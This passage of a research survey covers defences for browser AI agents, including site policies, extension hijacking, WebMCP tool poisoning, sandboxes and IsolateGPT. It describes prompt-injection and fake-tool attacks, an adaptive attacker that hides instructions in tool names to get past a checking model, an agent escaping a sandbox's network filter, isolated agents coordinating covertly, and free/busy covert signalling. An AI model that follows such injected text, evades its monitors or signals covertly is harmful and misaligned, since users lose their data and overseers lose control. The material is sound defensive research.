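Chrome's two lists treat everything on the airline's site alike, so an agent that may click "search" may also click "cancel booking" unless another layer blocks it. *ceLLMate*, the Chrome extension, is designed to distinguish such actions using website developers' descriptions of what requests to their sites do.

Clicks are hard to police because clicking the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it. Blocking one route to a page doesn't help much either. When the researchers prohibited an agent from navigating directly to the discussion site Hacker News, it reached the site through a search engine.

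But an action that changes anything on a website normally has to send a request to the site's servers. A request to place an order looks different from a request to view the basket, whichever button the agent pressed. The developer lists these requests and their meanings in a file called an agent sitemap. Developers or other trusted parties then write policies for them, such as "allow a purchase up to a maximum amount".

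When the user sets a task, a language model selects the policies that the task needs, using only her instructions and the policy descriptions. She confirms the policies, and they stay fixed unless she changes them. For the employee's trip, they might allow the agent to search for fares and make one purchase below $500 but not to change her passport details. Without the limit of one purchase, the agent could make two purchases of $499.

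To test enforcement, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that did what an attacker would want. The scripts attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a service for storing program code, including deleting projects and adding the attacker's access keys. The user's task required only reading and writing issue reports. *ceLLMate* blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the enforcement works even when an attacker fully controls the agent, but every attack needed an action that the policies prohibited. An attacker who wanted the agent to post something harmful in an issue report would have succeeded.

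In a sequence of 11 page visits, the checks raised the total time from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0, depending on the length of the sitemap. An agent usually spends much longer than that waiting for its model.

Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. On 32 shopping tasks with details such as a maximum price, three models from 2025 chose the right policies and filled in every detail correctly 81 to 97 per cent of the time. The user is supposed to catch the remaining errors when asked to confirm.

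*ceLLMate* also refuses vague requests. It would let the employee buy a ticket from an airline she names, but it would give the agent no permissions for "find me a flight" because that request doesn't name a website. This is a serious drawback for people who want an agent to find the website for them.

The biggest obstacle is that websites would have to write and maintain the sitemaps. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions. If a sitemap leaves out a dangerous request, users are no better protected than before. An airline has some reason to do the work because it doesn't want false bookings, but a small hotel may never do it. The lists in Chrome are cruder but work on any site today. The two approaches would work well together. Chrome would control which sites the agent may visit, and a sitemap would limit what it may do on sites that have one.

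### When an extension gives the orders

All these defences assume that the agent's commands come from the right source. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which an ordinary browser extension sent the commands instead. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that the five affected products share one structure. A component in the browser can view the screen or carry out actions, and the model on the company's servers sends it commands. The component accepts commands from only one trusted website, such as Gemini's own.

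This is a sensible use of origins, because no other website can impersonate Gemini's. But browsers let extensions alter websites, as ad blockers do. The researchers' extension used two common permissions, one to change pages and one to change network traffic, to put its own code into the trusted page. The component then accepted commands from that code as if it came from the vendor. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this from prompt injection, because the attacker can issue complete instructions instead of having to fool the model with hidden text.

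| Product | What the extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read files on the computer, take screenshots, and switch on the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read files and browsing history, and take screenshots | Paid $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; paid $5,000 |
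| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Paid $600 |

The public vulnerability database lists the Chrome flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw with 4.2. For the other three products, the evidence is Forever Security's own account. Trent reported patches only from Google and Microsoft. Nobody has seen criminals use these attacks, and they work only if the victim has already installed the malicious extension. But the permissions it requests are so common that a user would have little reason to refuse them.

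Earlier, in May, CyberScoop reported that the security company LayerX had found a flaw that let any other extension, even one without special permissions, give hidden instructions to Claude's Chrome extension.

*ceLLMate* offers no protection here because it runs as an extension and assumes that no other extension interferes with its traffic. A browser maker could, however, build the same checks into the browser.

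### Several agents in one browser

BragJack matters especially for a browser with several agents because some agents, such as Codex, can be extensions with broad permissions. A dishonest travel agent with similar permissions could try to take over the browser's built-in agent instead of asking it for help.

Even honest agents share a great deal. Nobody appears to have measured how much, but some of it is clear from how the products work.

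Agents share cookies if they use the same browser profile. AI Central's *open sesame* points out that Comet, Claude in Chrome and the Codex extension all work inside the user's signed-in sessions. Comet is a separate browser, but the two extensions can run together in one copy of Chrome. If one of them signs in to an employee's airline account, the other can use the account too. The airline would receive the same cookies from both extensions, so it couldn't use them to tell which agent had made a booking.

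Agents can also share tabs and browsing history if their permissions allow it. An extension that can read all sites can read a page that another agent opened. According to Berschadski, Chrome records the pages that its own agent visits in the background in the user's normal history and tags them as an agent's actions. The tag helps the employee see what she didn't do herself. However, another agent with permission to read her history could also see which pages the first agent visited, and might learn that she had been looking for a new job.

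Conversations are more separate, because each vendor normally keeps its own. The lists of permitted sites are separate too, which is a problem because no common list covers both Chrome's agent and Codex. Chrome's origin lists apply to Chrome's agent, while Codex follows its own rules about which sites it may use.

Suppose the calendar agent may open only the calendar and the travel agent only the airline's site. The travel agent asks about Thursday, and the calendar agent replies with the client's name and the meeting's purpose. Each agent has used only the sites on its list, but the travel agent now has confidential calendar data in its conversation and can type it into the airline's site. If the browser added the calendar's origin to the travel agent's list along with the message, the rule from Trail of Bits would detect the transfer, but it would then block the booking.

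Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend giving each origin its own isolated agent. A calendar agent would then see only the calendar, and an airline agent only the airline's site. Hidden text on one site could reach another site's data only through a message between agents. Such a message can be much easier to check than a web page. A calendar page contains names, notes and locations that are hard to filter, but the answer to "Which days is she free?" can be a short list of dates, and a browser could refuse to pass on anything else.

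## What goes wrong when web pages offer tools to agents?

WebMCP lets websites communicate with agents through short, structured messages. A page offers an agent a few functions with fixed inputs, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press.

### How a page offers a tool

Suppose the airline wants agents to book seats through its website. With the interface that Klepper and Beaufort describe in *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), this takes five steps:

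1. A script on the airline's page registers a tool. It supplies a name such as "book_flight", a description in ordinary language, the input format (a flight number and a number of passengers) and the function to run.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page currently has.
3. The agent's model picks a tool by reading the names and descriptions, then fills in the inputs.
4. The browser passes the inputs to the function, which runs inside the page with the employee's signed-in session.
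5. The function's result goes back to the model.

A site can also turn an ordinary web form into a tool by adding labels to it. Scripts can add or withdraw tools at any time.

The model still has to read text from the page when it chooses a tool and when it receives the result, and either text can contain a prompt injection. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) also warns that a tool's inputs can collect more personal information than the task needs. A shop's dress search might reasonably have inputs for size and price, but it could also have inputs for the customer's age, her location and whether she is pregnant, and an agent that knows these details might supply them all.

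### Who supports it

The Web Machine Learning Community Group is writing the specification, *WebMCP*. The group is hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, but *WebMCP* is a draft and, according to its opening notice, is neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one. An unofficial guide, also called *WebMCP*, reproduced the group's list of supporting products on 5 November 2026. The table below adds details from other sources.

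| Product | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Public trial in versions 149 to 156 |
| Edge | Public trial from version 150, with a listed end date of 17 November |
| Brave | Experimental, in its Leo assistant |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Available in the built-in browser |
| Firefox | No settled position |
| Safari | Opposed |

In these trials, websites sign up to test an unfinished feature on real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* estimated that the full release would come in Chrome 157. The Edge date comes from Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial page.

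Safari's developers announced their opposition in June. Grigsby (2026) reported in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* that they would rather improve the HTML that describes a page's buttons and forms, which would also help people who use screen readers.

The security work on WebMCP is unfinished. In August, reviews of its architecture, privacy and security were still pending, and the description of the threats it should withstand was only a draft (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). The interface has also changed repeatedly. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the W3C group removed or replaced during the year. Both studies below used a polyfill, a JavaScript imitation of the browser feature, so their results may not transfer exactly to Chrome's own version.

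### Why the tool list doesn't show who wrote a tool

An airline's page often loads scripts from other companies, for example to measure traffic or select advertisements. An advertisement in a frame keeps its own origin, but a script loaded directly into the page runs with the airline's origin. The same-origin policy does not separate that script from the airline's own code, and the script can register tools too.

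For each tool, Chrome's list includes the origin and window it came from, but nothing that identifies the script that added it. If an advertising script added a fake booking tool, the fake would have the same origin and window as the airline's own tool.

Even without WebMCP, a malicious script in the page could do a lot of harm, such as reading whatever the employee types there. With a tool, the script can also request information that was never on the page. For instance, if the travel agent has read the employee's calendar, a tool with an input called "purpose of trip" might get the agent to send her client's name.

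### The tool-poisoning experiment

In their June 2026 study, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues tested what a malicious script in the page could do. Agents had to save an article to a knowledge base, email a sales report, check out a shopping basket and update a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

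| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the real tool and register a fake under its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the fake before the real tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put the misleading instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |

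A more capable model offers little protection when an attacker replaces a tool's function. The model correctly chooses the tool called "checkout", but the browser runs the attacker's function instead. Every replacement succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as it did against the much older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Replacing a tool usually broke the task, because the fake did not do the real tool's job and the agent got stuck at the first step. Attacks that used a misleading description left the real tools in place and presented the fake as an extra step, such as one to take before sending any email. The agent took that step, which leaked the data, and then usually finished the task. A user who received the expected sales report would have had little reason to suspect anything.

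The low completion rates for replacement are not very reassuring, because Lee and colleagues attribute them to how they built the fake tools. They note that an attacker's version could return a convincing success message so that the agent carried on.

Long descriptions worked less well than short ones overall. Claude ignored the 1,203-word version in all 40 runs, perhaps because the references to compliance standards that padded it looked suspicious.

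Timing mattered for both kinds of attack. In a separate test, replacing a tool before the agent started worked every time, but replacing it after the agent had fetched the tool list never worked, even when the agent had not yet called a tool. Lee and colleagues conclude that the fake must be in place before the first call, but these results suggest it must be in place by the time the agent fetches the list. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the replacement happened only after a trigger during the session and still succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

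Misleading descriptions lost their effect more gradually. They worked 82 per cent of the time when the attacker added the tool before the agent had handled any sensitive data, 62 per cent when it was added after that, and 28 per cent when it was added just before the final action. Freezing the tool list when a task begins would therefore stop some attacks but not the most effective ones, in which the fake tool is already on the list.

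The researchers also tried two defences, which reduced the success rate of every attack in the table to zero. One rejected a tool if another origin had already registered its name, and the other limited the data a third party's tool could receive. With the defences on, agents still called the fake tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. A browser can therefore prevent a leak even when the model is fooled. However, the researchers simulated the origin checks in the software that connected the agent to the page. In a real page, the airline's script and the advertiser's would have the same origin, so the browser would have no basis for treating them differently.

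### What ownership tokens fix

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026), from the same researchers, proposes a design that addresses part of this problem. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives the script an ownership token that other scripts can't forge. A script must present the token to overwrite or withdraw the tool. Attempts to do this to another script's tool succeeded in all 20 runs without tokens and in none of the 20 runs with them.

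The token shows only that the same script has come back, so it can't confirm that the script belongs to the airline. If an advertising script registers "book_flight" first, it gets the token for that name, which then prevents the airline's own script from replacing the fake tool.

Lee and colleagues recommend two changes to the specification but did not test either. The browser would record which script registered each tool, and the site would declare which scripts it trusts to offer tools. Websites already use a similar declaration, called a Content Security Policy, to tell browsers where scripts may come from.

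Sites can reduce the risk in the meantime. An airline could register its tools before loading anyone else's scripts, although a later script could still add a tool under a new name. A site that offers no tools can switch WebMCP off for its pages to stop an advertiser's script from registering any.

### Checking what tools tell the model

Ownership tokens don't stop a tool's owner from writing malicious instructions. Phalanx therefore sends the descriptions, input formats and results of suspicious tools first to a model that can't call tools. Another model does the user's task. The researchers compared this with weaker defences, making 80 attacks of each kind.

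| Location of the malicious instruction | No defence | Trust labels only | Text removed by fixed rules | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 69 succeeded | 71 succeeded | 25 succeeded | 0 succeeded |
| Tool's returned value | 42 succeeded | 38 succeeded | 2 succeeded | 2 succeeded |

Trust labels were useless here because every script that registers a tool receives a valid token, so the malicious tools got good labels too.

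The separate reader reduced the number of successful attacks in returned values from 42 out of 80 to 2. Fixed rules did equally well by replacing the returned text with placeholders, but this would be no use to an agent that needs the text, such as one that has asked for a list of fares.

The reader did not measurably reduce the agents' usefulness. The agents completed 56 of 80 tasks when attacked through descriptions and 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

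Tool names were a bigger problem. In the two attacks that got past the reader, the agent called a malicious tool because its name suited the task, before the reader had finished its checks. In a further experiment, where fixed rules removed the tool descriptions, attacks never succeeded when the tool's name was irrelevant, but they succeeded 25 per cent of the time when the name suggested a common step and 70 per cent when it suggested an essential one. The reader blocked all of these attacks.

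But the reader did badly against an attacker who adapted. The researchers gave a simulated attacker the reader's instructions and told it which attempts had worked. The attacker got 15 of 16 attacks past the reader by moving the malicious instruction into the tool's name, typically after one rewrite. The perfect score on descriptions therefore applies only to attacks that stay the same. Lee and colleagues suggest holding back every call until the reader has checked all the text, including names, but they have not tested this.

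### Tools that outlast their page

W3C TAG's *Question* (2026) explains that WebMCP keeps a separate set of tools for each document. Many websites change what the user sees without loading a new document. If the airline's site works this way, a tool from its special offers page might still be available when the employee opens her booking.

Phalanx detects these changes and withdraws tools that belonged only to the earlier page. Withdrawing a tool had little effect on an attack in which the text it returned contained an instruction to make a bank transfer, because the instruction was already in the agent's conversation. The attack succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with no defence and 70 per cent when Phalanx withdrew the tool. With only 20 runs for each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

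Attack success fell to zero when Phalanx also stopped treating the text the tool returned as trusted. Without that step, some agents stopped work to ask the user to approve the invented transfer. Asking for approval is a poor safeguard here because the user may assume the agent has a good reason to ask.

### Why a hint is not proof

The author of a tool can attach four hints to it in Chrome:

- "readOnlyHint" indicates that the tool only reads information.
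- "untrustedContentHint" warns that the result may contain text from strangers, such as reviews.
- "consequentialHint" marks serious or irreversible actions, such as booking a flight.
- "debugging" marks tools meant for developers, so that ordinary agents can ignore them.

Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, encourages honest authors to use the first three so that agents can take care or ask for confirmation when needed. The last becomes available in Chrome 156.

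A malicious author can set the hints to whatever helps the attack. According to hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the specification acknowledges that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Safari's developers cited this passage in their objection.

Google advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise (Chrome for Developers). That exception is safe only if the tool's author is honest. Agents would do better to believe hints that call for more caution and ignore those that call for less. Asking the user about a tool marked as consequential does little harm even if the hint is wrong, but an agent should still apply its usual checks to a tool marked as read-only. agent-browser, a tool for controlling browsers, follows this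 principle and does not let a page's hints override its own controls.

A tool with an accurate read-only hint can still do harm. A flight search may change nothing on the airline's site but still send the employee's travel dates to an advertiser. Phalanx monitors tools declared read-only for unexpected network traffic and downgrades the trust labels of those that produce it, but only after the first leak has happened.

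The evidence is unclear on how strongly the read-only hint influences models. In one part of the June study, malicious tools with this hint and no misleading description succeeded 87 per cent of the time. The comparison tools never succeeded, but they also had a less persuasive name, so the hint may not have caused the difference. In the wider test across all four tasks, tools relying on the read-only hint succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

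Honest authors can also find hints hard to apply. At a meeting in May, Johann Hofmann of Google pointed out that drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but a calendar invitation to other people is harder to classify (W3C). He also argued against aiming hints at the model. The browser could instead use them to hide certain tools from the model, which would work even if the model had been fooled.

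Google also recommends limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and its name to 30. An agent that enforced these limits would reject the 1,203-word description from the June study, but it would accept "audit_logger", a 12-character name that Lee and colleagues gave to malicious tools.

OpenAI says the ChatGPT desktop app reviews each tool call and the information it would send, and asks the user before sharing personal details, even if she has already approved the website. It also asks her to verify any request for information from outside the current page. The employee might therefore notice a request for her client's name in a flight search, although she might think it normal for a business trip.

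### Tools in frames

Frames present a different problem because their content can come from another origin. Suppose the airline's page displays a hotel company's booking page in a frame, and the airline has built an agent into the outer page. The agent would be more useful if it could call the hotel's tools, but each company might then be able to misuse the other's tools.

In December 2025, the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group discussed whether to support agents that work across origins. Victor Huang of Microsoft warned that such agents would greatly enlarge the security model (W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025)).

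In April, Hofmann gave the example of a bank that offers a payment tool. A malicious site that displayed the bank in a frame could try to persuade the user's agent to call the tool, so the site would not need to call it directly. A framed site could also be the attacker, offering a helpful tool at first and later using it to mislead the agent. Dominic Farolino, also of Google, replied that a site could trick a human user into the same actions. Hofmann and others still wanted safe defaults, partly because developers copy example code without changing its settings (W3C).

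Chrome now requires three separate permissions before the airline's agent can use the hotel's tools:

- The airline's page must allow the frame to register tools.
- The hotel must name the airline's origin when it registers each tool it wants to share.
- The airline's page must ask for tools from the hotel's origin.

Google advises sites to expose a tool only to origins they would trust with the data directly. Even a tool that only lists a customer's favourite products reveals something about her.

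This arrangement works better than anything WebMCP offers for scripts, because the hotel's tools appear in the list with the hotel's origin. But it only controls which websites can see a tool, not how an agent built into the browser combines tools from different sites. Khushal Sagar, another member of the group, pointed out in April that agents will mix tools from the page and its frames, and that neither site can control this. ChatGPT's desktop app avoids the problem for now by not supporting tools that only embedded content provides.

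For agents that can use both companies' tools, Chrome for Developers recommends the same kind of limit as Chrome's own origin lists. This limit has the same weakness as those lists when a task needs both sites.

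## How are running agents kept apart?

Limiting an agent's access to websites and tools does little if it can get around the limits through another agent. For example, a travel agent without permission to open the calendar could still learn what is in it by reading the calendar agent's files. The usual solution is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what a program can read, change and contact.

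Developers mostly use sandboxes to protect the computer from the agents running on it, which doesn't necessarily protect the agents from each other. Two agents in the same sandbox may be able to read each other's passwords even if they can't access anything outside it.

### What agents may share

Agents that work for the same person can overlap in at least nine ways.

| What they share | What can leak or change | What separates it |
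|---|---|---|
| Process (a running program and its working memory) | One agent's code can read the other's data and keys, or alter its instructions | A process for each agent |
| Files | Documents, saved keys, startup instructions | Separate disks, or folders that the operating system keeps apart |
| Network | Internal services may trust any program on the same network | Separate networks, or a gateway that allows only approved addresses |
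| Credentials | Either agent can do whatever the account allows | A separate, limited credential for each agent |
| Browser profile | Cookies, history and open tabs | A profile for each agent |
| Saved memory | Private facts leak, and false notes mislead | A store for each agent |
| Model context (the text a model reads at one time) | One agent's private text, or instructions that affect the other | A separate model session for each agent |
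| Caches | Leftover data, or response times that reveal earlier requests | Separate caches |
| Services | Anything that one agent writes and the other reads | Separate accounts or copies, and limits on writing |

Shared model context has no real equivalent in older software. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) showed in *IsolateGPT* how one app can exploit it, using two ride-hailing apps they had written. One model read both apps' descriptions to compare fares. The malicious app's description contained an instruction to add $10 to the other app's fares, and the model followed it. The malicious app never touched the other app's code, files or accounts, so putting the apps in separate containers would not have prevented the attack as long as one model read both descriptions.

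Another example involved no attacker. A user gave a medical app his details, including recent heart surgery, and then asked a different app for a flight to Paris. The flight app's description called for any personal information already on record, so the model told that app about the surgery too.

### How strong are the different sandboxes?

The lightest option is to run each agent as a separate process. Processes have their own working memory, but two processes belonging to the same user can normally open the same files, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, has to enforce further rules. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that does this by blocking any file access, network connection or system operation that a policy doesn't allow.

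A container gives a program its own view of the files and network, but all containers on a computer share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a flaw in that kernel therefore affects all of them. A micro-VM, or small virtual machine, has its own kernel. According to *SideKernel* (2026), a malicious agent inside one would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host computer. Amazon uses micro-VMs called Firecracker for services that run customers' code, and companies such as E2B and Vercel run agents in micro-VMs.

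The term "remote browser" describes where a browser runs more than how it is sandboxed. Running the browser remotely keeps the agent off the user's computer, but how well the agent is separated from other agents depends on the sandbox the operator uses. The start-up times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

| Sandbox | Strength | Start-up time | What it leaves open |
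|---|---|---|---|
| Process with kernel rules (Sandlock) | Moderate, if the rules are tight | 6 milliseconds | Kernel flaws, and anything the rules allow |
| Container (Docker) | Moderate | 300 milliseconds | Kernel flaws, and any network or storage left connected |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | Strong | 100 milliseconds | Flaws in the virtual machine software, and permitted connections |
| Remote browser | Strong for the user's computer, variable between agents | No comparable figure | Signed-in accounts, and trust in the operator |

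On these figures, the stronger micro-VM starts faster than the container. Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. With a new sandbox for each of 30 commands, containers would add 9 seconds of waiting, micro-VMs 3 seconds and Sandlock about 0.2 seconds. Keeping one sandbox open for the whole job avoids most of the delay, but anything one command leaves behind can affect the next.

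These times probably understate the wait, since a sandbox also needs the right software and data before it can do useful work. *Readie* (2026) identifies this setup as a major cause of slow starts. Some faster systems let different requests share live data in memory, which can weaken the sandbox's isolation.

Containers sometimes fail. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) confirmed that a now-fixed flaw in widely used container software had let malicious containers reach the host's files. Rashidi also cites tests in which capable AI models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately left in containers.

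AgentBay, an Alibaba Cloud service, isolates remote browsers by giving each session its own virtual machine, private files and a network that refuses connections from other sessions by default (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025, *AgentBay*). A person can take control to type in a password. AgentBay destroys the whole machine when the session ends, so sign-ins don't build up there as they can in ChatGPT's cloud browser. Alibaba Cloud takes responsibility for the sandbox but makes customers responsible for protecting their agents from prompt injection.

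### Separate credentials and memory

A strong sandbox offers little protection if both agents hold tokens that give full access to the same account. For example, the calendar agent and the travel agent might run in separate micro-VMs, each with a token for the employee's whole work account. If a hotel review misleads the travel agent, that agent can use its token to open her email and move her meetings. It doesn't have to break into the calendar agent's sandbox, because its token gives it access to the data on her employer's servers.

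Sharing the token also makes it harder to clean up afterwards. The server may be unable to identify which agent moved the meetings, and cancelling the token would stop both agents from working. Separate tokens solve these problems only if each is also limited. Two tokens that each open the entire account would produce a better log but do almost nothing to prevent the attack.

The next improvement is to keep the token out of the sandbox, as the credential vaults described earlier do. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an early open-source system, runs each job in a new micro-VM with no network card. All traffic has to pass through software on the host computer. An agent that needs a key gets only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to the right website, the host software replaces the placeholder with the real key. It also removes the key from any reply that contains it.

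Removing the network card closes off routes that a filter might miss. In September, as Ghosh notes, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a route the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its developer's end-to-end checks, including one that tried to send a key in the wrong part of a request. But it limits only which servers an agent may contact, not what the agent tells them. If the host software adds the same account's key to requests from two micro-VMs, the agents in them still share that account.

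Saved memory also needs to be kept separate. If both agents write to the same store, a false note from the travel agent can mislead the calendar agent, however well their sandboxes work. Making the store read-only for the travel agent would stop it from writing false notes but not from reading private ones. With separate stores, the employee may have to repeat her preferences or approve sharing them. Deleting all memory after each task gives the cleanest separation, but she would soon get annoyed at having to repeat her seat preference every week.

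### What developers and platforms do

Some agent programs don't have even basic isolation. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available projects, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, from a list fixed in March. Of these, 17 per cent had no isolation, 45 per cent used separate processes and 31 per cent used containers. The other 7 per cent used WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment.

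Record-keeping was worse. About 40 per cent of the projects kept no security log, and only 5 per cent kept one designed to expose tampering. Without a log, a developer who discovers that a key was stolen is unlikely to find out which agent leaked it.

The survey counts a small hobby project the same as a major product, so the percentages don't show how many people use unprotected agents. AI agents helped to search the code, although people made the final judgements. When researchers rechecked 15 projects, they agreed on 94 per cent of the recorded details. More importantly for a marketplace, the categories describe how a project confines the code its agents run, so a project that put all its agents in one container would still count as using containers.

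Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents and had more than 36,000 in its registry early this year, does little to separate agents in the same account. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, found that these agents share all the account's secrets, such as saved passwords and keys. If a developer hosts a travel agent and a payments agent in one account, the travel agent also has access to the payment keys. Dey and Viradecha also found no sandbox between agents and no way to set permissions for each one. Usage limits apply to the whole account, so one faulty agent could presumably use up the other agents' allowance.

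Agentverse does not share saved data between agents. Dey and Viradecha list this as a shortcoming because agents that work together need some common memory. Keeping the data separate is a sensible default for security, so it is odd that the platform does not also separate agents' passwords. These findings come from an early 2026 audit of the platform's features, which did not test whether someone could break into one agent through another, and the platform has been changing quickly.

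Penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's agreement, give more direct evidence. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two tests that an IBM team carried out in 2025. Both products ran agents in containers that had far too much access.

The first product fixed bugs in software projects on GitHub. From its container, the testers could contact outside servers and reach internal storage that held copies of other projects using the product. An attacker who took over one job could therefore have read code from unrelated projects.

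The second product let customers build their own agents. Its containers had no limits on outgoing connections and still held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also survived from one session to the next, so one customer could have found what another had left. AgentBay destroys the machine after every session to prevent this.

Eykholt and colleagues found that the company's monitoring didn't flag their activity because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. They reported the problems to the developers. Two products are too few to tell how common such failures are, but the failures show why a product's use of containers is only weak assurance that its agents are kept apart.

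Good defences can also be difficult to configure. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw as of February 2026 and found that its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, usually with all the user's rights. Users can set rules for the whole program, an agent, a session or a tool, and which rule applies depends on a complicated order of priority. A user could tighten one rule without realising that a looser one overrides it.

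### IsolateGPT and its hub

Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to keep apps apart while letting them help each other. Each app runs in its own process with its own model session and memory. Apps can contact each other only through a central program called the hub.

In the travel example, it would work like this:

1. The employee asks for a flight that fits around her meetings. The hub's planning model chooses the travel app and notes that it may need a calendar.
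2. The hub starts the travel app and, with her permission, gives it the information it needs.
3. The travel app asks the hub for calendar help. It knows that IsolateGPT supports calendars, but not which calendar app she has installed, or whether she has one at all.
4. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and compares the request with its own plan.
5. She sees a permission box, with a warning if the plan did not include this request.
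6. If she agrees, ordinary code passes the request to the calendar app. Sending the answer back needs her permission as well.

She can save some of these permissions for later, but the app must still ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase.

Wu and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both running on GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With it, 7.6 per cent reached a permission box, always with a warning that the user would have had to ignore for the attack to succeed. The researchers did not measure how many people would ignore it. Because the test contained only attacks, it also doesn't show how often the hub would warn about legitimate requests.

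IsolateGPT was as accurate as the other version at tasks involving apps, but it was slower.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

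IsolateGPT slowed three-quarters of the requests by less than 30 per cent, a result Wu and colleagues emphasise, but 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none. For work that needs several agents, IsolateGPT took about twice as long. In a sample of the requests, it also cost 1.85 times as much.

Most of the delay came from extra planning by the models and from looking up saved information, and a better version could reduce it. The tests also started every app from scratch, whereas a real system could leave apps running. However, the researchers approved every permission automatically, so the table leaves out the time a real user would spend reading permission requests.

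### What the hub must be trusted with

Isolating the apps from one another concentrates much of the risk in the hub, which receives everything the user asks. The hub also keeps a memory covering all her apps, has a list of the apps she has installed, routes each request to an app, and writes the permission boxes. Anyone who took over the hub could read all of this and send her passport details to the wrong app while showing her a harmless description of the request.

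Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary code to pass messages in the hub, so text from an app can't make that code break its rules. But the hub's planner is a language model that reads the apps' descriptions, and the design assumes that somebody has vetted these before the apps reach the store. The record of skill marketplaces gives little reason to trust that assumption. A clever description might lead the planner to treat an unnecessary connection between two apps as expected, and the hub would then show the permission box without a warning.

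The hub also can't protect an app from malicious content that the app itself reads. If a malicious email takes over the email app, the hub can stop that app from fetching files through another app, but the design doesn't cover attacks that stay within the email app.

A browser's maker would be the natural operator of its hub. An employer might accept that for booking flights but would be more cautious about letting the same company hold notes from its confidential meetings.

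### Indirect channels

Agents that use the same service can communicate without sending each other messages. For instance, the travel agent might add a tentative flight to the employee's calendar, and the calendar agent would later read its title. Text from a hotel review could reach the calendar agent through that title, even if both agents were in perfect sandboxes and the hub had blocked every message between them.

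Removing the text doesn't completely close the channel. If the travel agent can only mark hours as free or busy, 40 hours still give it 40 yes-or-no signals, enough to send five letters at eight signals each. Two malicious agents could agree in advance on a code for reading these signals as text.

*How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated exchanged messages through shared infrastructure in July 2026. Isolation therefore has to cover every service that more than one agent can reach, including services not meant for communication.

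Leaks through caches are harder to notice. Companies that run language models often store intermediate results in a cache so that the model can respond faster to a prompt that starts like a recent one. If several customers share the cache, details of one customer's prompt may leak to another. Security Boulevard's *Session 6A* lists a 2025 conference paper on this problem, *I Know What You Asked*. Putting the travel agent and the calendar agent in different browsers would not prevent this, because the leak occurs on the model supplier's servers.

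Sandbox designers often leave such channels out of their guarantees. Wang and Zheng exclude leaks through timing and similar side effects, and Wu and colleagues accept that a determined app might infer which other app is helping it. Giving each agent its own cache, usage allowance and copy of a service would close many of these routes, but it costs money and slows the system down. Some services, such as the employee's real calendar, can't be duplicated. For those, a company can restrict which agents may make changes and keep a record of each change.

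### Where should the boundary be?

Which type of sandbox to use and which agents should share one are separate decisions. A company could use micro-VMs throughout and still give each employee a single micro-VM for all their agents.

| One boundary for each | What it keeps apart | What stays together |
|---|---|---|
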